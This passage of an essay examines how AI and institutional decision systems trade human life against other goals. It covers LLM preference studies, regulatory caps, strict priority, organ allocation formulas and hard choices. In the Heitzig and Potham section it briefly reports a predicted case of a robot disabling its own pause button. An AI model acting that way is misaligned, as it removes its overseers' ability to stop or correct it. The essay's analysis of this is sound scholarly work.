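Collecting more replies may not show whether a model ranks two options, either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of someone's preferences and asked which of two options that person would choose. When the list didn't settle the question, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide". Some replies acknowledged that nothing on the list connected the two options and then picked one anyway. The test was about other people's preferences,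 but it suggests that a model's failure to say "neither" is poor evidence that it has a ranking of its own.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a similar criticism of forced choices in general. A clear judgement, a painful decision between serious claims and an indifferent choice about something trivial all look the same in the data, though they may not deserve the same moral authority. A designer who trained an allocator on such data could not tell which decisions a person should make.

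A model may also have several rankings instead of one or none. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* finds that several rankings predict models' choices better than a single one, using questions that include dilemmas about which person to sacrifice. If the answers about countries also come from several rankings, a rate of ten to one is a kind of average over conflicting rankings, much like the conflicting results that the company's defensible weights gave for sites A and B.

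### Do the rankings predict what models do?

An exchange rate matters most if a model acts on it. To test whether models do, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Critics object that the question is obviously hypothetical. Mazeika replies that what a language model writes is what it does. That is fair for a model that gives advice, but the test still shows only that models' answers to two kinds of hypothetical question tend to agree.

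Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affected the quality of its work. They asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which prize went with each entry. Zhou and Ackerman compared the effect of the prize with the effects of other changes to the instructions.

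| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51% |
| Plea for a good performance or no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 41% |

The models could evidently write better or worse essays, but offering a prize they ranked highly didn't reliably change the quality. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than no prize. Allowing the models to reason before writing didn't help. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of desires that drive behaviour elsewhere, and that a disturbing ranking isn't necessarily a safety problem. They didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

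Their result is less reassuring about allocation than about motivation. A nurse may work equally hard for every patient and still give the last bed to the one from the better neighbourhood. Similarly, an AI system that distributes housing or medicine can do harm if it uses something like its ranking to choose between two applicants, even if the ranking doesn't motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which requests they refused and what advice they gave about donations, a task much closer to allocation than essay-writing is. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

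Developers can change these answers through training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played Americans with profiles drawn from census data. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 91% of new questions, up from 73% before training. The effect may not carry over to real decisions, for the same reason that the original answers may not.

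Developers can test an allocator more directly without a utility scale. They can give it the instructions and paperwork it will have in use, present pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality, and count how often the decision changes. This would show whether an American applicant is less likely to get the bed, though it wouldn't produce a figure like ten American lives to one Japanese life.

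## Constraints and strict priority for human life

If an AI system gives American patients fewer hospital beds, its developers can correct the weights. Some critics want a more basic change, so that no weight sets human life against money or machine output at all. There are three main ways to attempt this:

- A cap limits how much harm a plan may do, and the optimiser picks the cheapest plan within the limit.
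- Strict priority compares plans on risk to life first and considers cost only to break ties.
- Bounded compensation keeps the sum but limits how far gains elsewhere can make up for a loss.

### The price inside a cap

Suppose the company with the two-site job can split it, running *x* MWh of the 100 at site A and the rest at site B. The health damage is then 1,000 + 40*x* dollars, and the electricity costs 8,000 − 20*x* dollars. A regulator caps the damage at $3,500. The lowest electricity bill within the cap is $6,750, with 62.5 MWh run at A.

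If the regulator raised the cap by $1, the company could move another 0.025 MWh to A and save 50 cents. That saving is the cap's shadow price, the gain in the objective from loosening a constraint by one unit. It depends on electricity prices at the two sites, and the regulator never decided that avoiding a dollar of damage was worth 50 cents.

| Electricity per MWh at A and B | Saving from moving 1 MWh to A | Shadow price per dollar of damage |
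|---|---|---|
| $60 and $80 | $20 | $0.50 |
| $30 and $80 | $50 | $1.25 |
| $60 and $62 | $2 | $0.05 |

In the second row, the cap protects people better than a weighted sum with health at full weight, which would send the whole job to A. In the third row it protects them much worse, because the company still runs 62.5 MWh at A, doing $2,500 of extra damage to save $125. A cap gives the company no reason to reduce harm once it is below the limit, however little the reduction would cost.

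Regulators who never look at shadow prices can also miss chances to protect people. Suppose a nearby factory has its own cap, with a shadow price of $3. The regulator could lower the computing company's cap by $2 and raise the factory's by $1. The computing company would pay $1 more, the factory would save $3, and total damage would fall by $1. But people near the factory would breathe dirtier air, so a regulator might reasonably refuse the exchange.

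### A price that nobody chose

A regulator can set a cap for a reason that has nothing to do with exchange, such as the belief that nobody should have to breathe air below a certain standard, so a cap is not necessarily just a price in another form. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, cost cannot determine national air-quality standards.

How a regulator responds to a change in the shadow price can show whether it is applying a price. If electricity at A falls to $30 and the regulator keeps the cap at $3,500, it did not set the cap because of the 50 cents. If it loosens the cap whenever the shadow price passes $1, it is in effect applying a price of $1.

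The regulator's reasons don't change how ill people downwind get. A regulator who knows that another dollar of protection would cost 5 cents, and doesn't tighten the cap, has decided to leave them unprotected. Not knowing is a poor excuse, because the calculation takes only two lines. A price the regulator didn't choose differs from a chosen one as evidence of what the regulator values, but the regulator is no less responsible for the result. The regulator has to defend the level of the cap instead of a rate, and the shadow price is relevant to that defence.

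### When any risk to life comes first

Giving human life strict priority means setting no rate for trading it against other goals. If the two-site company adopts this rule, it runs the whole job at site B, because site A's power stations do more harm.

The difference in harm is $4,000. If all of it comes from deaths, then at the EPA's value of $10.7 million per expected death, running the job at A adds about a 1 in 2,700 chance that somebody dies. For a single kilowatt-hour, the extra chance is about 1 in 270 million. Under strict priority, the company must pay a million dollars, if necessary, to keep that kilowatt-hour at B. If only deaths have priority, it must also accept any number of cases of paralysis to avoid the same risk. Since B's power stations do some harm too, it shouldn't run the job at all unless the job saves lives.

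A defender of strict priority could reply that a million dollars would save more lives if the company spent it on ambulances. That is true, and strict priority requires the company to buy them. But it also requires the company to keep spending on safety as long as any risk of death remains, leaving nothing for relieving pain or teaching children to read.

Strict priority has no single-number form when the risk can vary continuously, but the practical trouble comes from uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers what such a rule could require when an act has only some probability of doing the forbidden harm. There are three possible answers:

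1. Any probability above zero rules the act out. Almost every act then becomes wrong.
2. Only certainty rules it out. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority never applies.
3. A probability above some threshold rules it out.

Huemer's example of the problem is the view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. A court can't convict anyone if it demands absolute certainty. If it accepts less, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years, and the judges know this.

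### Thresholds and tiny risks

A threshold seems the most sensible answer, but risks that each fall below it can together exceed it. Suppose the company may not do anything that adds more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a death. One job at A adds a 1 in 2,700 chance, so the company may run it, and the same is true of a second, identical job. Running both adds about a 1 in 1,350 chance, so the company may not run both. Huemer objects that if each of two acts is right whether or not the agent does the other, doing both can't be wrong.

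The company can escape the paradox by judging its whole plan against a limit on the total risk added in a year, instead of judging each job separately. The second job is then permissible only if the first doesn't run. But a yearly limit on risk is a cap on harm, and it has a shadow price like any other cap. Someone also has to decide whose jobs share a limit, or the company could split into ten subsidiaries and get ten limits.

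Another repair is to ignore very small risks, such as any below one in a million. Removing the safety check from the chatbot with a billion users gives each user a one-in-a-billion risk of death, which the company could then ignore. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one user dies is about 63%. If the company applies the threshold to this combined risk instead, the rule permits very little that affects so many people.

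Ignoring a risk also means that nobody has a reason to remove it, even when removal is free. Engineers could use tiny risks only to break ties between otherwise equal options, but then they would leave a risk in place if removing it cost one cent.

Huemer also considers limiting the rule to intended harm. It would then always be wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but a good enough purpose could justify harm that is only a side effect. However, people may be unsure of their own intentions, and the problem of risk returns when someone intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent. This version also does too little in the company's case, because the priority wouldn't cover deaths from pollution that nobody there intends.

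*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities against this kind of criticism and argues that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Even so, people who use a threshold or ignore tiny risks have to choose a number, though it is a probability rather than a price, and a small change in it can determine whether a plan goes ahead.

### A loss that no one person's gain can make up for

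The third approach returns to adding values together, as the hospital's formula did with its ceiling on throughput. Under that formula, no number of extra jobs could make up for losing five of the ten lives. That ceiling applied to a machine metric, and it is harder to limit how far gains to some people can make up for losses to others.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system should try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The paper measures power in bits. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits, so a choice between two outcomes is one bit and no choice is zero bits.

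A person with *W* bits of power adds −2^(−*W*) to the system's score. In simple cases this equals −1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options the person has. One option adds −1, two add −0.5, and 100 add −0.01. More options always raise a person's contribution, but never above zero. The full formula also discourages trading power now for power later, which doesn't matter here.

Suppose the system cuts someone's options from two to one, leaving them no choice. The score falls by 0.5. Giving more options to any one other person who already has at least two raises the score by less than 0.5, however many are added, so it cannot make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights.

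They claim this protection only against a single gainer, and it doesn't survive gains to several people.

| What each gainer receives | Gainers needed to outweigh one person's last choice |
|---|---|
| 5 options instead of 2 | 2 |
| 3 options instead of 2 | 4 |
| Unlimited options instead of 100 | 51 |
| 101 options instead of 100 | 5,051 |

The last row resembles the trade that critics of aggregation find intolerable. The system may take away one person's only option if about five thousand people who already have 100 options each get one more. This can happen because limiting how much each person can gain doesn't limit the total gain across many people.

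The formula has a setting, *s*, that controls how averse it is to inequality, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 1. At higher settings, a person with *k* options contributes −1/*k*ˢ. A setting of 33 would protect a person's last choice against any gains to eight billion others who each have at least two options. But if those eight billion people had ten options each, nothing they could gain would justify even a 1 in 10²³ risk of one person losing the last choice, so the formula would behave much like strict priority.

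Power also differs from welfare. A person in constant pain may have many options, and the formula doesn't count the pain. Heitzig and Potham tested their idea in a small simulated world with one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one human, the test couldn't involve trade-offs between people. They also predict that a robot that estimates it greatly increases human power might disable its own pause button, so limiting trade-offs doesn't by itself make such a system safe.

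### Floors below which nothing is traded

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, suggests a mixture called "constrained pluralism". Above certain minimum levels, institutions may trade one good against another, as long as they disclose how. Below those levels, gains elsewhere can't simply make up for a loss. For example, more convenient entertainment shouldn't offset the destruction of a community's basic health. Ruan describes four kinds of floor:

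- basic flourishing, which includes health and material security
- agency, which includes freedom from manipulation and the right to appeal to a human
- distribution, so that small gains to many can't hide severe harm to a minority
- the planet's physical limits

Many people think this way. Hardly anyone minds if a city trades library hours for bus routes, but most would object if it gave up clean drinking water for either.

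Ruan lists several ways to implement a floor, including hard limits, strict priority, vetoes and steep penalties, and these lead to very different decisions. Suppose 100 people are already below the health floor, and the budget is enough to lift only 60 above it. A hard limit that requires everyone to be above the floor rules out every plan. Under strict priority, the optimiser lifts as many people as possible above the floor before spending on anything else. Under a steep penalty, it could lift fewer than 60 if gains above the floor were large enough to outweigh the added penalty.

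Ruan's rule is also hard to apply to risk. It forbids any plan that pushes anyone below basic flourishing. Generating electricity at either of the company's sites might make someone seriously ill, so a strict reading forbids both. A looser reading needs a probability threshold above which the risk of illness rules out a plan. Ruan does not give such numbers, and argues that floors need democratic and professional justification because they aren't technical facts. That is reasonable, but until somebody sets the levels, an engineer can't tell which plans the rule forbids.

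### Germany's rule for driverless cars

Germany has put a version of strict priority into law. In 2021 it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. In its explanation of the bill, published by the Bundestag, the government noted that European rules still assumed that a person was in control of the vehicle.

Section 1e of the Act requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harm and must choose what to damage, it must consider the importance of each thing at risk, giving human life the highest priority. If it must choose which people to endanger, it may not weight them differently based on personal characteristics.

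The German rule gives priority to human life only when some harm is unavoidable. It therefore avoids the absurd demands of general strict priority, such as requiring the car to drive at 10 km/h to avoid every small risk. On an ordinary journey, the weighted sum in the car's planning software can still trade a little safety for speed.

In an emergency, the choice is easy if a car must hit either a pedestrian or a parked lorry. It is harder if the car must either break a cyclist's leg for certain or take a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing someone. The wording gives no threshold for the risk of death, so taken literally it favours breaking the leg.

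The ban on using personal characteristics rules out counting life-years, because the car may not favour a child of 9 over a woman of 90 on the basis of age. It doesn't settle whether the car should save five people rather than one, since the size of a group isn't a characteristic of any person in it. In 2017 a German ethics commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of people hurt could be justifiable.

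Age can affect decisions even when the software only counts expected deaths. An old pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, so a car that predicts deaths accurately and tries to minimise them will tend to steer towards the younger person. Software that ignores age treats the two alike but may cause more deaths.

### Cutting power to data centres in Texas

During a winter storm in 2021, millions of Texan households lost power and at least 246 people died, while the lights stayed on at some industrial sites. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the law that the state passed four years later partly to prevent a repeat. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) deals with power cuts to large users in three ways:

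1. Utilities must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting power to large users on the high-voltage network when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. This applies only to users connected after 2025, and it exempts critical industrial sites and critical gas facilities.
2. The grid operator may order new sites above 75 megawatts that have enough backup generation to switch to it or use less power. It must first use nearly all the other reserves it can buy on the market.
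3. The operator must set up a scheme that pays large users to cut their demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The law, which news reports have called a "kill switch", makes it possible to cut off a data centre. It doesn't give households strict priority, because it doesn't require data centres to lose power before homes do. A committee analysis from the Texas Legislature describes the aim as protecting households by making large users "share the load shed obligation". The 24-hour notice that the industry lobbied for applies only to the paid scheme.

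The exemptions don't match risk to life exactly either. According to Inside Climate News, an industrial customer counts as critical if losing power would create a dangerous condition at its own site. A data centre that runs a distant hospital's patient records might not qualify, even though cutting its power could endanger patients. Switching to diesel backup also shifts some harm to people who breathe the exhaust, although the law doesn't excuse anyone from emissions limits.

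The section on emergency cuts took effect on 20 June 2025 and is still in the 2026 code (Counsel Stack, *Large Load Demand Management Service*, 2025). In July 2026, Texas officials were still developing a programme to encourage cuts before an emergency (Weber, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*, 2026). That month, regulators approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, 2026). The governor paused new data-centre connections in August, and in September regulators adopted weaker connection standards than they had proposed in March (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026).

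### The value of lost load

Texas could instead decide by price. The value of lost load is what it costs customers to go without a megawatt-hour of electricity in a power cut. For Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), commissioned by the state's grid operator, economists asked households whether they would pay to avoid various power cuts, and asked businesses what the cuts would cost them. Replies came from 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses.

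| Dollars per MWh lost | 1-hour cut | 16-hour cut |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 3,964 | 1,091 |
| Small businesses | 666,907 | 239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | 22,721 | 9,463 |
| Average for the whole grid | 35,685 | 13,581 |

An operator that minimised the total value of lost load would cut off homes first. In a one-hour cut, keeping 100 MWh for homes instead of large businesses would save households about $0.4 million and cost the businesses about $2.3 million. A rule that protects homes therefore implies accepting at least $5.70 of business losses for each dollar that households say they would lose, whether or not anyone chose that ratio.

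The low figure for homes is a bad reason to cut them off. A home that would use 2 kilowatt-hours in the hour counts for about $8 in the calculation, partly because poorer households can't afford to offer more. The average also doesn't reflect how much more an outage could harm someone whose breathing machine needs power. The study provides little evidence about data centres in particular, since only 36 replies came from large customers and the researchers had to add data from another survey.

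Suppose the households' answers leave out the risk of death, and each home uses 2 kilowatts. At $10.7 million per expected death, one extra death for every 40,000 homes without power for 16 hours would be enough to put homes ahead of large businesses. A price that includes deaths can therefore lead to the same decision as a rule that protects homes, if someone estimates how many people a power cut would kill.

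The value of lost load is better suited to deciding how much to spend on preventing power cuts. At the grid-wide average, a new power line that prevents 1,000 MWh of one-hour cuts is worth up to $35.7 million. Texas regulators adopted the estimates for designing the electricity market, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*.

This calculation also depends on the rule for who loses power. Until now, Texas utilities have rarely cut off customers connected directly to the high-voltage network, even in severe shortages. Excluding these customers raises the average to $61,394, which Brattle considers the more relevant figure while that practice continues. If the new law spreads the cuts to data centres, the lower average, which includes them, becomes more appropriate, and the same power line is valued at $26 million less. Planners who use that figure might build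 less of the capacity that would keep both homes and data centres running.

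## Who sets the weights, and which choices go back to people

Every rule for rationing electricity or medicine contains numbers that somebody chose. Companies usually keep these numbers private, but the United States publishes the formula that ranks people waiting for a lung transplant. That formula puts a patient's chances of survival on the same scale as the distance to the donor's hospital.

### The American score for donated lungs

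When a donor's lungs become available, a computer gives every medically suitable patient a score out of 100, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The previous system, replaced in 2023, sorted patients into groups, for example by blood type and by whether they were within 250 nautical miles of the donor, and compared their medical condition only within each group.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for the transplant system, explains the arithmetic in its *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100% on each of eight characteristics. The computer multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results.

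| What earns points | Maximum until May 2026 | Maximum since |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Predicted survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Few compatible donors, because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ in the past | 5 | 4.7 |
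| Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

The curves that produce the ratings matter as much as the weights. The urgency curve is steep for the patients closest to death, which spreads out their scores. A patient expected to live for 200 of the next 365 days gets only 14% of the urgency points, while one with a few days left gets nearly all of them. One of HRSA's worked examples is a 69-year-old with the same 200-day expectancy who once donated an organ and is 260 nautical miles from the donor. This patient scores 40.7 points, including 12.9 for distance and 3.2 for urgency.

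### The price of 600 miles

In November 2025, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules, voted to raise the weight on distance in the lung allocation score from 10 to 15 and to shrink the other weights in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the change, which took effect in 2026, was a response to too many lungs going to patients out of order. HRSA had found that OPTN members skipped patients on the list more often after the new score was introduced. The board hoped members would follow the list if the patients at the top were closer to the donor and spread over fewer hospitals.

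The board also replaced the curve that turns miles into points, so the change is larger than the five-point increase alone. A patient used to lose about 1.3 points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles and now loses 9.

| | Patient X | Patient Y |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the donor, nautical miles | 400 | 1,000 |
| Expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 365 | 200 |
| Points for distance and urgency, old rule | 8.4 | 10.6 |
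| Points for distance and urgency, new rule | 12.8 | 7.0 |

The old rule offers the lungs to Y first, and the new rule offers them to X. Under the old rule, Y came first with fewer than about 275 expected days of life, but now Y comes first only with fewer than about 102. Those 600 miles used to offset three months of predicted survival after the transplant, and now they offset almost two years. OPTN's update gives the formulas but not exchange rates like these.

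Lungs deteriorate on long journeys, and patients lose out when hospitals ignore the ranking. But many people who commented on the web version of OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* thought the remedy was wrong. Several reported that OPTN's committee of lung specialists had unanimously opposed it. One patient cited early modelling that suggested more high-risk patients would die waiting. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that this skipping of patients had already fallen back to its earlier level under public scrutiny, so enforcing the existing rules would have been enough. Two doctors who run a transplant programme in Florida pointed out that hospitals unwilling to fly far can already decline distant offers. They feared that older patients with scarred lungs would wait longer.

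### How OPTN chose the original weights

For the original score, OPTN ran a public exercise in which anyone could compare pairs of characteristics, such as blood type and distance, and choose which was more important if all else was equal. The question is hard to answer properly because it leaves out how rare the blood type is and how many miles are involved. The hospital that weighted lives against computing jobs had the same difficulty.

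Valapour, a lung specialist, and colleagues report that several rounds of such analysis led to weights of 15% for patients' biology and 20%, later raised to 25%, for access for groups such as children. The committee wanted more evidence before setting weights for urgency, survival and distance, so the researchers simulated six versions of the score on patients listed in 2018 and 2019. According to Physician's Weekly, simulated deaths on the waiting list were 36% to 47% lower than under the old system, and fell further when distance had less weight. The simulations came before the new distance curve, so they can't show how much of that reduction is lost under it.

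The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes an online dashboard where the public could also change the weights and see how the order of patients changed. This is a better way to learn what a weight does than comparing "blood type" with "distance" in the abstract, though it doesn't show how many people would die under each set of weights.

### Asking about results instead of patients

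Bertsimas and colleagues simulated seven schemes for sharing livers, each with adjustable settings, and reported results for the whole country. Wang describes the underlying question as how many deaths fairness between regions is worth. Once someone fixes the settings, a scheme produces a single ranking whenever a liver arrives, so doctors don't have to weigh fairness against deaths each time. Policymakers make that judgment once, when they choose the scheme.

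Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, go a step further and calculate weights from people's preferences about results. They argue that asking which patient or characteristic should come first confuses means with ends. Their method has five steps:

1. They describe what a policy would achieve with six numbers: years of life gained per donated heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a heart within a year, transplant rates for people from poor areas and for people with few compatible donors, and the distance hearts travel.
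2. A participant sees two such profiles and picks one or answers "too close to call". In one pair, the second option gains 0.7 more years of life per heart and has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer patients from poor areas get a heart.
3. Each answer rules out some sets of weights. The program chooses the next pair so that the answer will cut away a large part of what remains.
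4. If 30 questions don't pin down the weights closely enough, a second procedure takes over, which is sure to reach the required accuracy if the answers are consistent.
5. The researchers average the participants' weights and train a neural network to match hearts with patients in a way that scores well on the weighted sum.

The method assumes that people's values fit a weighted sum, and the researchers prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose we know only that neither of two people ever thinks an outcome worse because one of the goals has improved. Finding the best outcome for the two together can then require information that grows exponentially with the number of goals. For weighted sums, the best methods need a number of questions roughly proportional to the number of goals. But the theorem concerns worst-case growth, so it doesn't show that a richer formula would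 be impractical with only six goals.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the exercise, answering about 40 questions each.

| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for people with few compatible donors | 0.10 | 0.16 |
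| Transplants for people from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short distances | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The participants then answered ten more random questions. Each person's fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% without the ones that were too close to call. Language models that read the participants' earlier answers and written explanations did slightly worse than the weighted sum. So the sum is a useful summary, although it gets about one clear preference in five wrong. Participants also disagreed a lot about how much deaths on the waiting list should count, which the average doesn't show, and a sample of 26 academics can't show what patients would prefer.

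In a simulation of nine months of real heart transplants in 2019, the current US policy scored 66% of what perfect foresight would have, and the new policy scored 95%. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the participants' weights, since a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life scored 92%. The weights mainly added fairness. Compared with the simple rule, they raised the transplant rate for people from poor areas from 61% to 66%, but reduced the years of life gained per heart by about 0.1.

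### Why an optimiser never finds a choice hard

Zilberstein and colleagues' program treats "too close to call" as a statement that two profiles are equally good. Someone who thinks that neither is better, and that a slight improvement to one wouldn't settle the matter, has to press the same button. Wang argues that this is a general failing. Choices between options that are neither better, worse nor equal are what Wang calls hard choices, and AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise them:

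1. An optimiser with several goals either combines them into one score or looks for the Pareto-optimal options.
2. A single score presupposes completeness, so every pair of options comes out as better, worse or equal.
3. A Pareto method does leave options unranked, but it leaves far too many. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal, because only one of them includes cake, yet nobody would hesitate.
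4. Pareto methods also can't separate hard choices from ties. Three apples and four oranges may be exactly as good for a shopper as one apple and seven oranges, or the shopper may be unable to rank them. Both bundles are Pareto-optimal either way.
5. Nothing later in the process restores the distinction.

Measuring how undecided a system is doesn't help either, because a model that gives each of two options a 50% chance may lack information or may rate the options as equal.

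Language models are an awkward case because they can label a choice as hard and explain why. Wang answers that when someone asks whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, the model is predicting what a decision-maker would say and has no stake in the seafood or the architecture. That seems right, but an adviser that labelled hard choices accurately would be useful however it produced the labels. Wang's doubt about accuracy is more serious. To learn the labels, a model needs examples in which people have separated hard choices from ties and from uncertainty, and few people draw those distinctions.

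Wang derives three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. The "blockage problem" is that, in Wang's view, often no precise weights are correct, so designers have none to give an optimiser. The "untrustworthiness problem" is that people may not want to hand decisions to something that never hesitates. We would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. The "unreliability problem" is that forced choices can mislead AI systems that learn from people, because a booking for Lisbon looks the same whether the traveller preferred it or picked it arbitrarily.

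The argument about trust is the weakest of these because, as Wang admits, people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to hesitate. The argument about learning from choices is much stronger, because a system that treats an arbitrary pick as a preference will repeat that pick in thousands of other cases.

### Several sets of weights at once

As a remedy, Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring formulas with slightly different weights, like the set of scores that can represent an incomplete ranking. The agent is indifferent between two options if all the formulas rate them as equal, and it reports a hard choice if the formulas rank them differently. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each have a reasonable ranking.

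A computer could compare the rankings from OPTN's two lung rules and flag any pair of patients they rank differently. Both rules favour a patient who is closer and sicker than another. But they rank X and Y in opposite orders, so the computer would flag that pair. It would still flag them if Y had one day less to live, because such a small change shouldn't settle a hard choice.

The remedy shows that Wang's argument applies only to optimisers with one set of weights. Somebody still has to decide which formulas to include. The agent flags almost nothing if their weights span a narrow range, and almost everything if the range is wide. Wang insists that the formulas stand for equally permissible weightings, not guesses at an unknown correct one, but the agent can't distinguish these cases because the formulas would disagree about the same pairs in both. Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects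 it to be slower and more expensive than using a single score.

### What to do with a hard choice

After recognising a hard choice, an agent still has to resolve it. For Wang, this means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might by working out what sort of person he wants to be. Wang calls the difficulty of getting AI to do this the "resolution problem". Some systems can adjust their own reward, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes. If a system could revise its goals as freely as a person can, it might change them in ways we would regret, and its decisions would be harder to explain.

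The alternatives are to pick arbitrarily or to ask a person. A random pick is fast, takes little computation, and can be fair. But Wang worries that it disconnects an agent's choice from its reasons, which would matter if we wanted to hold AI agents accountable.

In an interview with Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, Ruth Chang said that current AI systems force a ranking on options that are on a par, and that they should learn to recognise such cases and present them to people. People can then commit to one option and so create a reason for it, which she thinks no machine can do for them. She compared AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Even if none of these choices is bad, the child ends up living the parents' version of the child's life.

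Wang agrees that machines fail to recognise hard choices but thinks Chang's case for the remedy has gaps. Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, although a chatbot and a car's planning software handle choices very differently. She assumes that machines must recognise hard choices because we do, though nobody expects this of older software. She also defines a hard choice by the reasons that bear on it, whereas Wang holds that no existing machine responds to reasons. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

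Chang's comparison with parents explains why it matters, at least for choices about one's own life. The comparison is less convincing for organ allocation. If a surgeon commits to helping the sickest patients first, that may give the surgeon a new reason to choose Y, but X still needs the lungs just as much.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies Chang's theory to the commitments of whole communities and proposes ways for the people a system affects to object while engineers design, train and use it. In one of its examples, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition software and got false matches with arrest photos. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low for such a sensitive task. The threshold determines how many innocent people the police will stop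 for each suspect they find, so it isn't obvious that Amazon or the police should set it alone.

### Too many choices, too little time

Suppose a driverless car picks a path ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If one choice in a thousand is hard, the car will ask its passenger for help 36 times an hour, with a tenth of a second to answer each time. Wang accepts that handing such choices to people would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of the car. The same goes for automated trading and some uses in medicine. Spizzirri similarly argues that, for AI in general, asking people about every decision doesn't scale.

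Even when there is time to refer a choice to a person, they may approve whatever is on the screen. A nurse with 200 flagged cases to clear before the end of a shift will probably accept the option at the top of each page. The hospital's records will then show 200 human judgements, even though nobody compared the options.

Lung allocation had the opposite problem. People could override the ranking, and they did it so often that OPTN changed the formula. Their reasons seem to have been largely logistical, so most of the decisions that went back to people were not the morally hard ones.

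It is more workable to ask people about rules than about individual cases, as in the liver simulations, because a committee can spend months on a choice that a computer then applies thousands of times. Some patients won't fit any rule, so the lung system lets a transplant programme ask a review board to give a patient extra points. The doctor who knows the patient flags the case, so the computer doesn't have to detect that it is unusual.

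### Weights that people can change later

The weights are easier for people to revise if they are applied after training instead of during it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares these two ways to build software that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has sepsis. Engineers can build the hospital's priorities into training by penalising missed cases more than false alarms. Or they can train the software only to give accurate probabilities and apply the priorities afterwards. With the second method, if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should act whenever the probability is at least 10%. If it later decides that a missed case is only four times as bad, it can raise the threshold to 20% without retraining the software.

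Gans proves that, under certain conditions, applying priorities after training is at least as good as building them into training, for every decision based on the prediction. This is because building them in can reduce the reward for learning fine distinctions. Suppose half the patients have a 5% risk of sepsis and half have a 25% risk. Software trained with built-in priorities might learn to report 15% for everyone. That is the correct average, but no threshold can pick out the patients at higher risk.

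The main condition is that building in priorities weakens the incentive to learn, and Gans shows that this can fail to hold under some common ways of scaling the penalties. The people who use the predictions also have to apply the right threshold. If staff on a busy ward can't reliably do that, Gans accepts that building in the priorities can work better.

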